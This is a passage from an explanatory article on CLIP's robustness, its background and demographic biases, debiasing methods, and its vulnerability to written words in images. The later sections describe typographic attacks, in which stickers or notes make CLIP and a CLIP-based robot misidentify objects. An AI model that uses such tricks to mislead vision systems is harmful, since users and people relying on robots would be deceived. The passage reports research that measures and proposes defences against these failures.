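| Images alone, then category names found in the text | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Fang and colleagues pretrained a model on Flickr photos without their captions. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's, and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's pictures showed little or no effective robustness, which rules out the loss as the main cause. The remaining difference is the kind of image in the training set. In their account, language helps indirectly, because developers can train on any picture that has text beside it and don't need people to label a varied collection.

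Language may still contribute directly to CLIP's robustness. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles. Both kinds of model became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP consistently did better. The researchers suggest that the richer captions explain the difference, though they didn't vary the captions in this experiment to check.

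### Training without drawings

A varied web collection might help a model by teaching it to recognise objects in any style, including styles absent from its training data, or simply by containing a lot of drawings. Because OpenAI's collection is private, researchers test these explanations with LAION, a public collection of web image-text pairs that other groups have used to train CLIP-type models.

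*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near duplicate in LAION's 400 million pairs, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP did better on sketches that resembled something in its training data. It correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

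Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed LAION images that closely matched the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measured by the cosine similarity of CLIP image embeddings, and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8% on sketches, compared with 50.2% before. Its ImageNet accuracy was 68.3%, and the trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts a sketch score of about 14% at that accuracy. Its effective robustness, the margin above that prediction, was therefore still about 31 points. They concluded that close matches to the test images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

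But the deletion only removed pictures close to the test images in both content and style. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, it deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other things. In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed pictures in these styles whatever they showed. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images had fine-grained texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, had flat or simplified texture. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the images assigned to a group belonged there.

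At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, or about 16 million pictures, against at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Even after the earlier deletion, at least 6.4% had remained. The researchers kept the 57 million images that were clearly natural, trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on them, and compared it with models trained on other sets of 57 million. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures of the wrong kind:

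| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The random sample also differs from the natural one in other ways, since it includes collages and pictures that are mostly text. The missing renditions still explain the drop, because replacing 13 million images with renditions was enough to restore the score. The drop was similar at every training-set size tested, from 4 to 57 million images.

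Models trained without renditions had as much effective robustness on changed photographs, such as ObjectNet's odd viewpoints, as models trained with them. The web collection's natural images are therefore enough for robustness to new photographs, but a model mostly needs drawings in its training set to be robust to drawings. Photographs still help somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

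### Styles the model has never seen

Kempf and colleagues tested how far CLIP can go beyond the styles it trained on. They started from 0.5 to 10 million image-text pairs, nearly all photographs, and added pictures from DomainNet, which shows 345 kinds of object as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. This let them decide exactly which objects appeared in which styles. For sketches, they always tested the same categories, which the model had seen in photographs, and varied what else it had seen:

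| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside the list of candidates | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test categories | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art and the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model had never trained on a sketch. Adding sketches of some of the candidate categories to the training data slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learned to assign any sketch to one of the categories it had seen sketched. By contrast, adding sketches of objects that weren't on the candidate list closed about half of the remaining gap.

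This helps reconcile the two experiments on LAION. When the researchers deleted only the close matches, millions of sketches of other things remained, and a model could combine what it learned from those with what it learned about dogs from photographs. When they deleted every rendition, the model had no sketches to learn from. Kempf and colleagues suggest this explanation but say they can't exclude other factors, and their models are far smaller than OpenAI's.

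Quick doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some categories and on all the other styles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those categories and 1.7% of doodles from the rest. It apparently processed doodles separately instead of using what it had learned from the other styles. Kempf and colleagues traced which units inside the image encoder mattered most for each category in each style, and found that doodles shared fewer of these units with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. This correlation doesn't establish what caused the failure, but it fits the idea that a model can carry what it learns about an object over to a new style only if the two styles share visual features.

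### Handwritten digits

OpenAI had already found a simple case of this in 2021. MNIST, one of the easiest tests in machine learning, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% right, compared with 99.75% for people, so it made about 48 times as many errors. It also did worse than logistic regression on the raw pixel values, which doesn't represent shapes or strokes.

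The comparison with logistic regression is a little unfair, since that classifier learned from thousands of labelled digits and CLIP from none. But CLIP can read printed text in pictures reasonably well, so the digits themselves weren't new to it. OpenAI searched the training data for images resembling MNIST's and found almost none. It concluded that CLIP does little to fix the poor generalisation of neural networks, and instead relies on a training set so varied that almost any picture will resemble something in it. The MNIST result shows how easily that assumption fails. A user with unusual images, such as scans from a rare instrument, can't infer from CLIP's 88.9% on renditions that it will work on them.

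### Can CLIP name a style?

CLIP keeps information about a picture's style, although a model could in principle recognise a cat in both a photograph and an etching by discarding it. In 2021 OpenAI researchers found single units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to particular styles of art, among a larger group they called multimodal neurons. Style information helps during training, because a web caption that says "watercolour" is easier to match if the image embedding records the medium.

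Kempf and colleagues' results on doodles show that training captions affect how a model represents style. When half of the captions named the style, the image embeddings of doodles formed a separate region from those of the same objects in other styles. When no captions mentioned style, the embeddings were much closer together. Accuracy on doodles of unseen categories was close to zero in both cases, at 1.7% and 0.7%, so the final embeddings of different styles can overlap without the model recognising the objects.

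CLIP recognises that a picture is a painting much more easily than it identifies the style. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) tested several CLIP models with captions of the form "an artwork in [style] style". All of them were moderately accurate, but less so than when matching artworks to descriptions of their content. Some of the wrong answers were visually plausible, as neighbouring movements share techniques and critics also disagree about where one ends.

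Higher scores for style can partly reflect familiarity with individual painters. Researchers often classify paintings by comparing image embeddings, without captions, and usually include works by the same artist in both the test pictures and the labelled examples. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) repeated such a test on 320 paintings from four movements, assigning each painting the most common style among its five nearest neighbours. This was right 87% of the time, but only 77% when Ashton excluded other works by the same painter. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so most of the advantage over chance remained. Accuracy barely changed for Impressionism and Cubism but fell by 20 points for Surrealism.

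Surrealist paintings share subjects and ideas more than brushwork or geometry, so a picture by Dalí may have little in common with one by Magritte except the label. Ashton found that individual artists were barely recognisable in movements with a recognisable style, whereas Surrealist artists were recognisable even though their movement's style barely was. The test shows that embeddings can record a painter's manner, but it didn't use captions, so it doesn't show how often CLIP would pick the right painter's name from a list.

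### Style words in the captions

CLIP scores a picture against everything the caption says, so when the candidate captions differ in both style and content, a match in style can outweigh a mismatch in content. Suppose the picture is a sketch of a cat and the captions are "a photo of a cat", which has the right animal, and "a sketch of a dog", which has the right style. A perfect model would give each caption a share in proportion to how likely such a picture is under that caption. Suppose that one in 1,000 pictures captioned "a photo of ..." is a sketch, compared with one in two captioned "a sketch of ...", that 90% of pictures captioned "cat" show a cat, compared with 1% of those captioned "dog", and that style and animal are independent. The likelihoods are then $0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$ for "a photo of a cat" and $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ for "a sketch of a dog", so the perfect model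 gives "a sketch of a dog" 85%.

These numbers are invented, and others would make the cat caption win. The training objective doesn't rank objects above styles, so the outcome depends on how reliably each word goes with each kind of picture on the web. If both captions begin with "a photo of", the style term cancels, and with these numbers the cat caption gets about 99%. A user who wants the object named should therefore give every candidate the same style words.

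The choice of style words in the template affects CLIP's results, though it wouldn't for a perfect model if styles and objects were independent. Matching the template to the pictures can help. In the test described earlier, naming the style added as much as 3.7 points on sketches. The text encoder probably gives "a sketch of a zebra" a vector that depends less on colour and more on outline and stripes, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

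The standard templates already contain many style words. OpenAI's 80 templates for ImageNet (Hugging Face hosts a copy) include "a sketch of a {}", "a cartoon {}", "a doodle of a {}" and "art of a {}". Three of the seven templates in OpenCLIP's shorter list, in *zero shot metadata*, describe origami, a video game and art instead of a photograph. Averaging over either list gives each category a vector that doesn't lean entirely towards photographs, which ought to help when the pictures vary in style or the user doesn't know the style in advance.

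Templates don't explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred combinations of template lists, category names and synonyms on one trained CLIP model, including bare names and random words in place of templates. Some seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because guessing is equally inaccurate on photographs and sketches and so brings the two scores closer together.

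## What social and background associations does CLIP take from web data?

CLIP can give a caption a high score because of things in the picture that the caption doesn't mention. Contrastive training raises a caption's score for any visible feature that makes the caption more likely. Web photos of polar bears usually show snow, so snow raises the score of "a photo of a polar bear".

The formula for a perfect model gives the size of this effect. Let $a$ be the animal's appearance and $b$ the background, and assume that the two vary independently among pictures with the same caption. The scaled scores of two captions $y_1$ and $y_2$ then differ by

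$$\log\frac{p(a \mid y_1)}{p(a \mid y_2)} + \log\frac{p(b \mid y_1)}{p(b \mid y_2)}$$

Suppose a bear's appearance favours "polar bear" over "brown bear" by 5 to 1. Suppose also that snow appears in 70% of pictures captioned "polar bear" and 5% of those captioned "brown bear", while grass appears in 5% and 50% respectively. If the bear is on snow, the odds for "polar bear" rise to 70 to 1. If it is on grass, they fall to 1 to 2, and the perfect model picks "brown bear". Learning the background lowers the training loss because these odds are right for pictures that resemble the web's, but they would be wrong for a zoo that keeps polar bears on grass.

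Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove for a simplified case that the background can override the object. Each picture belongs to class $y = 1$ or $y = -1$ and has two features. The object feature is centred on $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The background feature is centred on $\mu$ or $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and its sign agrees with $y$ with probability $p$. If the background feature is strong and $p$ is close to 1 in training, linear encoders trained contrastively get at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$ of the pictures with the wrong background wrong, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

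$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ near 1, $\kappa$ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%, worse than guessing. CLIP's encoders aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't predict CLIP's error rate. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which 80% of each class had the same background colour. On pictures with other background colours, it was about as fragile as a model fine-tuned on plain labels, even when the training captions named the colour.

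### Animals in unusual places

Wang and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal to measure the effect in real photographs. They collected photos of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share pictures of wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP-type ViT-B/32 on the photos and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photos on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

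| Model | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP-type ViT-L/14 | DataComp, a filtered web collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
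| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds, whereas OpenAI found the reverse for sketches and renditions. The comparison favours the ImageNet classifiers because the test photos were chosen using a CLIP-type model's mistakes. ImageNet-A is biased the other way, since its photos were chosen using an ImageNet classifier's mistakes. Accuracy dropped less for CLIP-type models that were larger or trained on filtered data. Adding more unfiltered data made little difference. With a ViT-B/16, the drop was 20.9 points after training on 400 million LAION pairs and 20.0 after 2 billion.

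Some of the harder photos may be harder for reasons other than the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the animal in each photo, put it on plain grey and enlarged it. This shrank the gap between the two sets from 15.0 to 8.5 points for CLIP ViT-L/14, so more than half of the gap remained without the original backgrounds. Part of the reduction may have come from enlarging the animal, in which case the background accounts for even less of the gap.

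Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid one region of the picture at a time from CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured how much the chosen caption's score fell. By this measure, the background drove only 6.7% of the errors on CounterAnimal, and the share was nearly the same in the easier and harder sets. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. But this method probably underestimates the background's influence. When the captions for two cats have nearly equal scores, a little grass can decide between them even though most of the score comes from the animal.

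Their own second experiment suggests that backgrounds matter a good deal. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, hardly at all for some categories and by more than 50 points for others. Using the same objects removes the main objection to CounterAnimal, though the editing may have altered some of them.

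An older test, Waterbirds, shows the same birds against different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Removing the background helps if the program picks the right part of the image to keep. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to pick it, CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. Without the label, it reached 86.8%, and on another test with shuffled backgrounds accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%.

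### Rare and common concepts

Web data also determines how well CLIP learns an object. OpenAI had suspected that accuracy depends on how often a subject appears in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts, mostly category names and nouns from standard benchmarks. They counted the image-caption pairs that matched each concept in four public collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs. A pair matched if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model detected the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP-type models trained on those collections.

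Average accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of points. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points, the next 10 points take another 9,000 examples and the 10 after that another 90,000. Since a perfect model wouldn't favour a caption for being common, the trend reflects how much a real model has learned about each concept.

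CLIP models recognise common concepts better than rare ones, and near copies of the test pictures in the training data do not seem to fully explain the gap. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell, but common concepts still did better. The same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a different mix of concepts. Rare concepts may still be harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity, since many of them are species with close lookalikes.

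In every collection, more than two thirds of the concepts were very rare, and they tended to be the same ones. Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP-type models, accuracy on these pictures was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the largest models.

### Labels for faces

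OpenAI tested how CLIP labels people by having it classify 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. The candidate labels were 14 ordinary ones, one for each combination of seven race categories and two genders, plus "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
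|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave Black people non-human labels far more often than it did people of other races, repeating one of the most offensive errors of earlier photo-tagging systems. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The high rate of crime-related labels for White people is more surprising. One possible reason is that web captions seldom mention that a person is White, which would make the ordinary labels for White people match their photos less strongly. In a separate test, zero-shot CLIP classified race correctly for only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% for the other groups together. A linear probe reached 93.4% on the White faces, so the image embeddings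 contained information that zero-shot classification with captions did not use.

Children and teenagers received the harmful labels most often. OpenAI then added the label "child" and repeated the test with the same network and photos. The share of 3-to-9-year-olds with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, and for ages 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their twenties it barely changed, from 16.3% to 15.0%. CLIP always picks a label from the list, so without "child" it had given children's faces whichever wrong label fitted best.

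Whoever writes the candidate list therefore determines much of the harm, and with CLIP that can be anyone who can type a few captions. A list for sorting family photos doesn't need "criminal" on it, and a shop that uses CLIP to search for "shoplifters" will get matches even if nobody stole anything. The cut-off for accepting a label also affects the harm. OpenAI matched photos of members of the US Congress against 300 occupations. When it accepted any label with a share of at least 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a cut-off of 4%, the top labels for both were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator".

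### Associations inside the network

A better list of candidate labels can keep a bad association from deciding the answer, but the association stays in the network. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined single units in one of CLIP's ResNet image encoders, using the pictures that activated each unit most and images generated to activate it as strongly as possible. OpenAI's summary of the paper describes a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America, and a unit that responds both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas.

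That last unit fits the FairFace result, but its response doesn't establish that it caused the wrong labels. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, tested cause more directly in a CLIP-type ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion LAION pairs. The model chose among 42 occupations for images from FACET, a set of photos of people at work. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of the male doctors. It correctly labelled 83.1% of the female nurses and 44.9% of the male nurses.

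The image encoder has 384 attention heads, parallel components that each gather information from across the picture. Yasser and colleagues found four whose output matched words for gender more closely than words for the occupation. They replaced each one's output with its average over all pictures, so it no longer varied with the person shown. A measure of the link between gender and predicted occupation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points from 64.3%. Random heads from the same layers did not produce this effect, so it is real, but about 95% of the measured bias remained. Age bias was spread more widely through the network, and removing heads had less effect on it.

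### From the training pairs to the model

Researchers had long blamed the training data for such associations but could not measure the link. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION's pictures. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the whole collection would predict, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often.

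Contrastive training teaches a model ratios much like these. A rise of 206% is a ratio of 3.06, whose natural logarithm is 1.12. At CLIP's scale of 100, that adds 0.011 to the cosine similarity if nothing else in the picture matters, which is enough to decide between two closely matched captions. In OpenAI's own test, CLIP gave crime-related labels most often to White faces. This differs from the pattern in LAION, but CLIP was trained on different data, and the share of images given each label also depends on which other labels are available.

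Girrbach and colleagues measured how closely the model's gender associations follow its training data, using more than 2,000 words for occupations and social roles. For each word, they compared the share of women in the training images whose captions used it with how much closer the word's embedding lay to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's bias, depending on the test pictures. The rest may come from indirect associations between words or from training itself. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't White.

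### What debiasing costs

Most methods for reducing these biases change CLIP's embeddings after training. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can reduce accuracy. Some earlier methods embed captions such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", then remove everything that lies in the directions of those two vectors. Both vectors also encode "doctor", so this removes some information about the occupation too. The paper's method removes only part of the difference between the two vectors, using a formula that limits how far each embedding can move.

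Lian and colleagues' limit on the change in similarity is loose compared with the small differences that decide which caption CLIP picks. If the gender component has length 0.1 in both the image and the text embedding, their formula allows its complete removal to change the similarity by as much as 0.2. They report that accuracy held up in their experiments, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee that CLIP will pick the same caption.

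Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, compare the cost of several methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. They searched FairFace with queries that mention no gender and measured how far the more common gender exceeded its expected share in the first 1,000 results, where 0 means balance:

| Method | Gender skew | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 68.3% |
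| CLIP-clip, which drops the embedding entries most informative about gender | 0.133 | 67.8% |
| Biased-prompts, which removes gender directions from caption embeddings | 0.161 | 65.1% |
| Joint V-L, which trains an extra network to debias images and texts | 0.101 | 68.0% |
| Han and colleagues' method | 0.080 | 70.4% |

The three earlier methods lowered ImageNet scores by 0.3 to 3.2 points, although gender has nothing to do with most of ImageNet's categories. Han and colleagues avoid this loss by correcting only some queries. Their program checks whether the best match for a query is about as similar to descriptions of demographic groups as to the query. If so, it adjusts the encoder for a few steps towards a balanced set of results, then resets it before the next query.

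The higher ImageNet accuracy comes from the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, not from debiasing. The method uses that model's scores to adjust the encoder on every query, including those it doesn't debias, and ViT-L/14 by itself is about 7 points more accurate on ImageNet. The method also needs extra computation for each query, and it reduced age skew on FairFace only from 0.657 to 0.641.

In medicine, trying to make CLIP fairer can reduce accuracy more. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) repeats tests of FairCLIP, a method meant to make CLIP's diagnosis of glaucoma, an eye disease, fairer across groups of patients. FairCLIP was fairer than ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 by ethnicity and language but less fair by race and gender. It was also less accurate for every attribute tested, often by about 3 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

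## Why can a word written in the picture override the object?

CLIP links objects with their written names, much as it links polar bears with snow. In 2021 Goh and colleagues taped a note reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had labelled the bare apple correctly, but with the note attached, it labelled the apple an iPod with near certainty, according to Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter. CLIP also mistook a dog for a piggy bank because of dollar signs written in the picture.

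OpenAI uses the term "typographic attack" for changing a model's answer by putting written words in the picture. A handwritten note in the photograph is often enough. Goh and colleagues also got the effect with linear probes, which use no captions. The writing therefore changes the image embedding, so other classifiers that use the embedding can make the same mistake.

Written words can also help CLIP classify an image correctly. The newsletter summarises a test in which Stanislav Fort added a handwritten sticker with the correct name to each test image in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 100%.

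### Units that respond to a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues found a likely cause in a ResNet image encoder, where single units can respond to both a thing and its written name. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. OpenAI calls such units multimodal neurons, after cells reported in the human brain in 2005. The best known of these responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

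Another of CLIP's units responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, which explains the mistake with the dog. A "positivity" unit responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". The same study found the units with offensive social associations.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, measured how closely the image encoder connects written words with the things they name. They replaced each caption with a picture of the category's name in plain lettering, so that a photo of a playground had to match a picture of the word "playground". Using only the image encoder, CLIP correctly matched 15.6% of photos from 365 kinds of place and 10.6% of ImageNet's photos, compared with 0.3% and 0.1% for guessing.

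CLIP can also read words it has probably never seen. Materzyńska and colleagues made pictures of random letter strings and had CLIP find the matching text among 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 62% of these strings and 76% of real English words. The image encoder must therefore represent the letters themselves as well as the meanings of familiar words.

### Why training teaches CLIP to read

CLIP learned to read as a side effect of its training, because web captions often repeat the words in their pictures. The caption of a book cover is usually the title, and the caption of a product photo tends to include the brand name on the packet. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION. They found writing in 54.6% of the images, and in 61% of those cases the caption shared at least one word with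 the writing. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% if near matches count.

When a training picture contains the words of its caption, reading them is an easy way for CLIP to lower its training loss. If no other picture in the batch of 32,768 contains those words, matching the letters is enough to find the pair, whatever else the picture shows.

Lin and colleagues then painted over the words that appeared in both picture and caption. CLIP's average similarity for these pairs fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over randomly chosen areas. At CLIP's scale of 100, that difference changes a caption's weight in the softmax by a factor of about 32. Captions may repeat printed words more often in LAION than on the web as a whole, because LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28, which favours pairs whose text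 CLIP can read.

The formula for a perfect model shows how a word can outweigh an object. Suppose the look of the fruit favours "Granny Smith" over "iPod" by 10,000 to 1. Suppose also that the word "iPod" is legible in one in 10 pictures captioned "iPod" and one in a million captioned "Granny Smith", so the writing favours "iPod" by 100,000 to 1. If the look of the fruit and the writing are independent given the caption, the perfect model favours "iPod" by 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a specific word rarely appears in an unrelated picture by accident, so it is very strong evidence about the caption unless somebody has taped a false label to the apple.

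### Is the list of captions at fault?

Shah objected to the claim that CLIP mistakes the labeled apple for an iPod. The ImageNet categories include "Granny Smith" and "iPod" but nothing like "an apple with a note saying iPod". Since CLIP has to choose from these categories, its answer doesn't show whether the embedding represents the apple as well as the note.

The commenter Gwern Branwen replied that people had already solved the problem with better captions, and linked to demonstrations. Shah then reported that better wording significantly reduces these errors, and concluded that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how much the new captions helped.

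The longer caption can score highest even if the model doesn't represent which of the two is the object, because it contains both "apple" and "iPod" and so can match both the fruit and the writing. Adding such captions is also impractical as a general remedy, because the user would have to guess the written word in advance. Covering every pairing of an ImageNet object with another category's written name would take 999,000 captions. But Shah was probably right that information about the apple survives in the embedding, since some defences recover the object by changing only the captions.

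### How often the written word wins

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built the largest test of this failure with real photographs. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For comparison, the researchers made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note.

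Each model chose between two captions, one naming the object and one naming the written word. Neither caption mentions the note, so Shah's objection applies here too. But a person given the same two captions would choose the clock, and anyone who uses CLIP to sort pictures by what they show needs it to do the same.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
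|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI's pairs | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's pairs | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP-type ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| CLIP-type ViT-L/14 | CommonPool, a public web collection | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Google's web pairs | 99.2% | 81.4% |

Adding a note with a written word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average across 99 models. OpenAI's own models did much worse than most. When the only options were the object and the written word, both OpenAI models in the table chose the word more often. Larger notes lowered accuracy further. Larger models were no more robust than small ones, and models with smaller image patches tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because finer patches make the letters easier to distinguish.

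Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP team had trained on different web collections, and the training data made a large difference. A model trained on part of CommonPool scored 88.7% with the writing visible. A model trained on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had selected from the same pool by match score scored only 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that CLIP gives high scores to pairs whose caption repeats the printed words. Developers who filter web data with CLIP therefore probably pass on some of its weakness to the models they train.

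Printed words don't always override objects in models that match those words strongly. Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION matched words on blank backgrounds more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP did. Yet a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION scored 62.5% on Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs, while OpenAI's scored 40.1%.

Chat models that use CLIP as their image encoder can have the same problem. LLaVA, an open chat model, uses a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Its 7-billion-parameter model was right on 58.4% of the pictures with visible writing. Its 34-billion-parameter model, which uses the same image encoder, was right on 84.9%. GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model from 2024, was right on 96.8%. A stronger language model can apparently make up for much of the encoder's weakness, though some large models did worse than smaller ones.

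### A robot that fetches the sticker

A robot that mislabels an object can take the wrong action. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested this in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object such as a cup, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put one sticker in the scene with the requested object's name on it.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials. It took the sticker itself in 37 of those 40, and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. The researchers selected the 59 trials from 1,199, keeping only those in which the robot could complete the task without a sticker or failed only at the last step, putting the object down.

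The robot's original object detector wasn't vulnerable to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to it. They argue that the resulting design resembles that of other robots, and they separately misled a navigation robot that already used CLIP. The 68% failure rate still comes from a system they built for the test.

The researchers' robot used CLIP to compare many parts of the scene with the name of the requested object. Parts showing other objects had similarity scores of 0.17 to 0.25, and the right object scored 0.28 to 0.30, so they set the cut-off at 0.28. A sticker with the object's name can score in the same range as the object, so no cut-off reliably separates the two.

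The robot also stored each label in a map of the room and acted on it later without checking again. Iranmanesh and Liu propose confirming a label from several viewpoints, treating labels as suspect when the picture contains printed text, and running the classifier again just before grasping. The last check may not help much by itself, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked up the object, so the same classifier would probably have given the same answer.

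### Where the reading happens

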